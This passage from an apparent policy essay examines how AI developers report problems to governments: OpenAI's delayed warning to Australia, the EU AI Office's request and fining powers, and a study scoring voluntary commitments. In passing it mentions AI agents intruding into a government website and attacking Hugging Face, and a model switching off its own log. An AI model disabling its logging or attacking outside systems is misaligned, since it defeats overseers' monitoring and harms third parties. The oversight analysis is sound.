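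Meanwhile, OpenAI was cooperating closely with other governments. Around the time AISI was testing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI knew about the intrusion or would soon learn of it. OpenAI's decisions about the test and the warning fit the prediction that relationships mostly help developers share milder news. A pre-release test helps OpenAI find problems it can fix, but disclosing an intrusion into a government website brings press coverage and possibly legal action. The comparison is imperfect, because AISI had worked with OpenAI for years and the Australians who needed the warning may not have known anyone there.

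Formal duties might not have helped either, because an intrusion that injured nobody probably wouldn't count as an incident under California's law. A developer whose models can reach computers anywhere needs to know whom to call in each country, and it needs a rule that staff must call before they finish investigating.

### Informal cooperation and compulsory requests in the EU

The European Union has tried to combine informal contact with legal powers. In its July 2025 guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models, the European Commission encouraged companies to cooperate closely and informally with its AI Office while training their most capable models. The aim was to help companies comply and avoid release delays. The Commission also said it expected these companies to report information proactively.

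The companies' duties under the AI Act began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Since then, it has been able to demand documents and information from a developer, and it may open a structured dialogue with the company first. A formal request must state its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. A company that refuses or gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

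This is close to the enforcement pyramid that Ayres and Braithwaite proposed. An official who hears from an engineer that a model switched off its log can ask the engineer's employer for an explanation, then hold a structured dialogue with the company, then demand the test records. The White House would find it harder to interfere than it did with AISI, because a developer that sells its models in Europe has a legal duty to answer the Commission. The developer could still avoid the question by delaying the model's European release.

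The power to fine a company for an incomplete answer also partly addresses the problem in Dye's model, in which managers can hide bad news because nobody knows they have any. Once the Commission asks whether a company has run a particular test, the company risks a fine by staying silent. But officials first have to know what to ask, as the FAA's experience with Boeing showed, and informal conversations during training are one of the best ways to find out.

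A company's lawyers may worry that a casual remark will lead to a formal request months later, and may therefore insist on attending every conversation. The AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, which should reassure companies about publicity but not about enforcement. These protections also mean the public may learn little from companies' answers.

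Researchers could compare what developers volunteered to the AI Office before and after August 2026. Fewer informal briefings would suggest that the new powers had made companies more guarded, while more would support Ayres and Braithwaite. The comparison would be difficult because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face weeks earlier, which led officials everywhere to ask more questions.

### Scoring companies' promises to the White House

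Nearly all of this evidence comes from individual episodes. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is more systematic. It scored 16 companies on eight commitments that the Biden administration obtained from developers, beginning in 2023. One was to share information with other companies and governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. OpenAI had the highest overall score, 83 percent, and the average was a little over 50 percent.

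The scores are based on what companies had disclosed publicly. This is a sensible way to judge a promise to publish something, but it works badly for a promise to share information privately. A developer that phoned AISI every week with its worst test results but never mentioned this in public would score lower than one that published a page about its government partners but told them nothing important. Outsiders know how much Anthropic showed AISI and CAISI largely because Anthropic decided to write about it.

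Wang and colleagues recommended that companies disclose how they keep their commitments in a way others can verify. When information is shared privately, the recipients could do some of this verification. AISI or CAISI could publish how many problems each developer volunteered in a year, how serious they were, and how long after discovery the developer reported them, without describing the problems themselves. OpenAI received its high score a year before it notified Australia, and a record of reporting times might have shown whether its delay in notifying was unusual.

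Developers made new voluntary promises in September 2026, when Trump asked them to do "tremendous self-policing". By November, according to ABC News, his administration had not said how it would monitor whether developers kept these promises.
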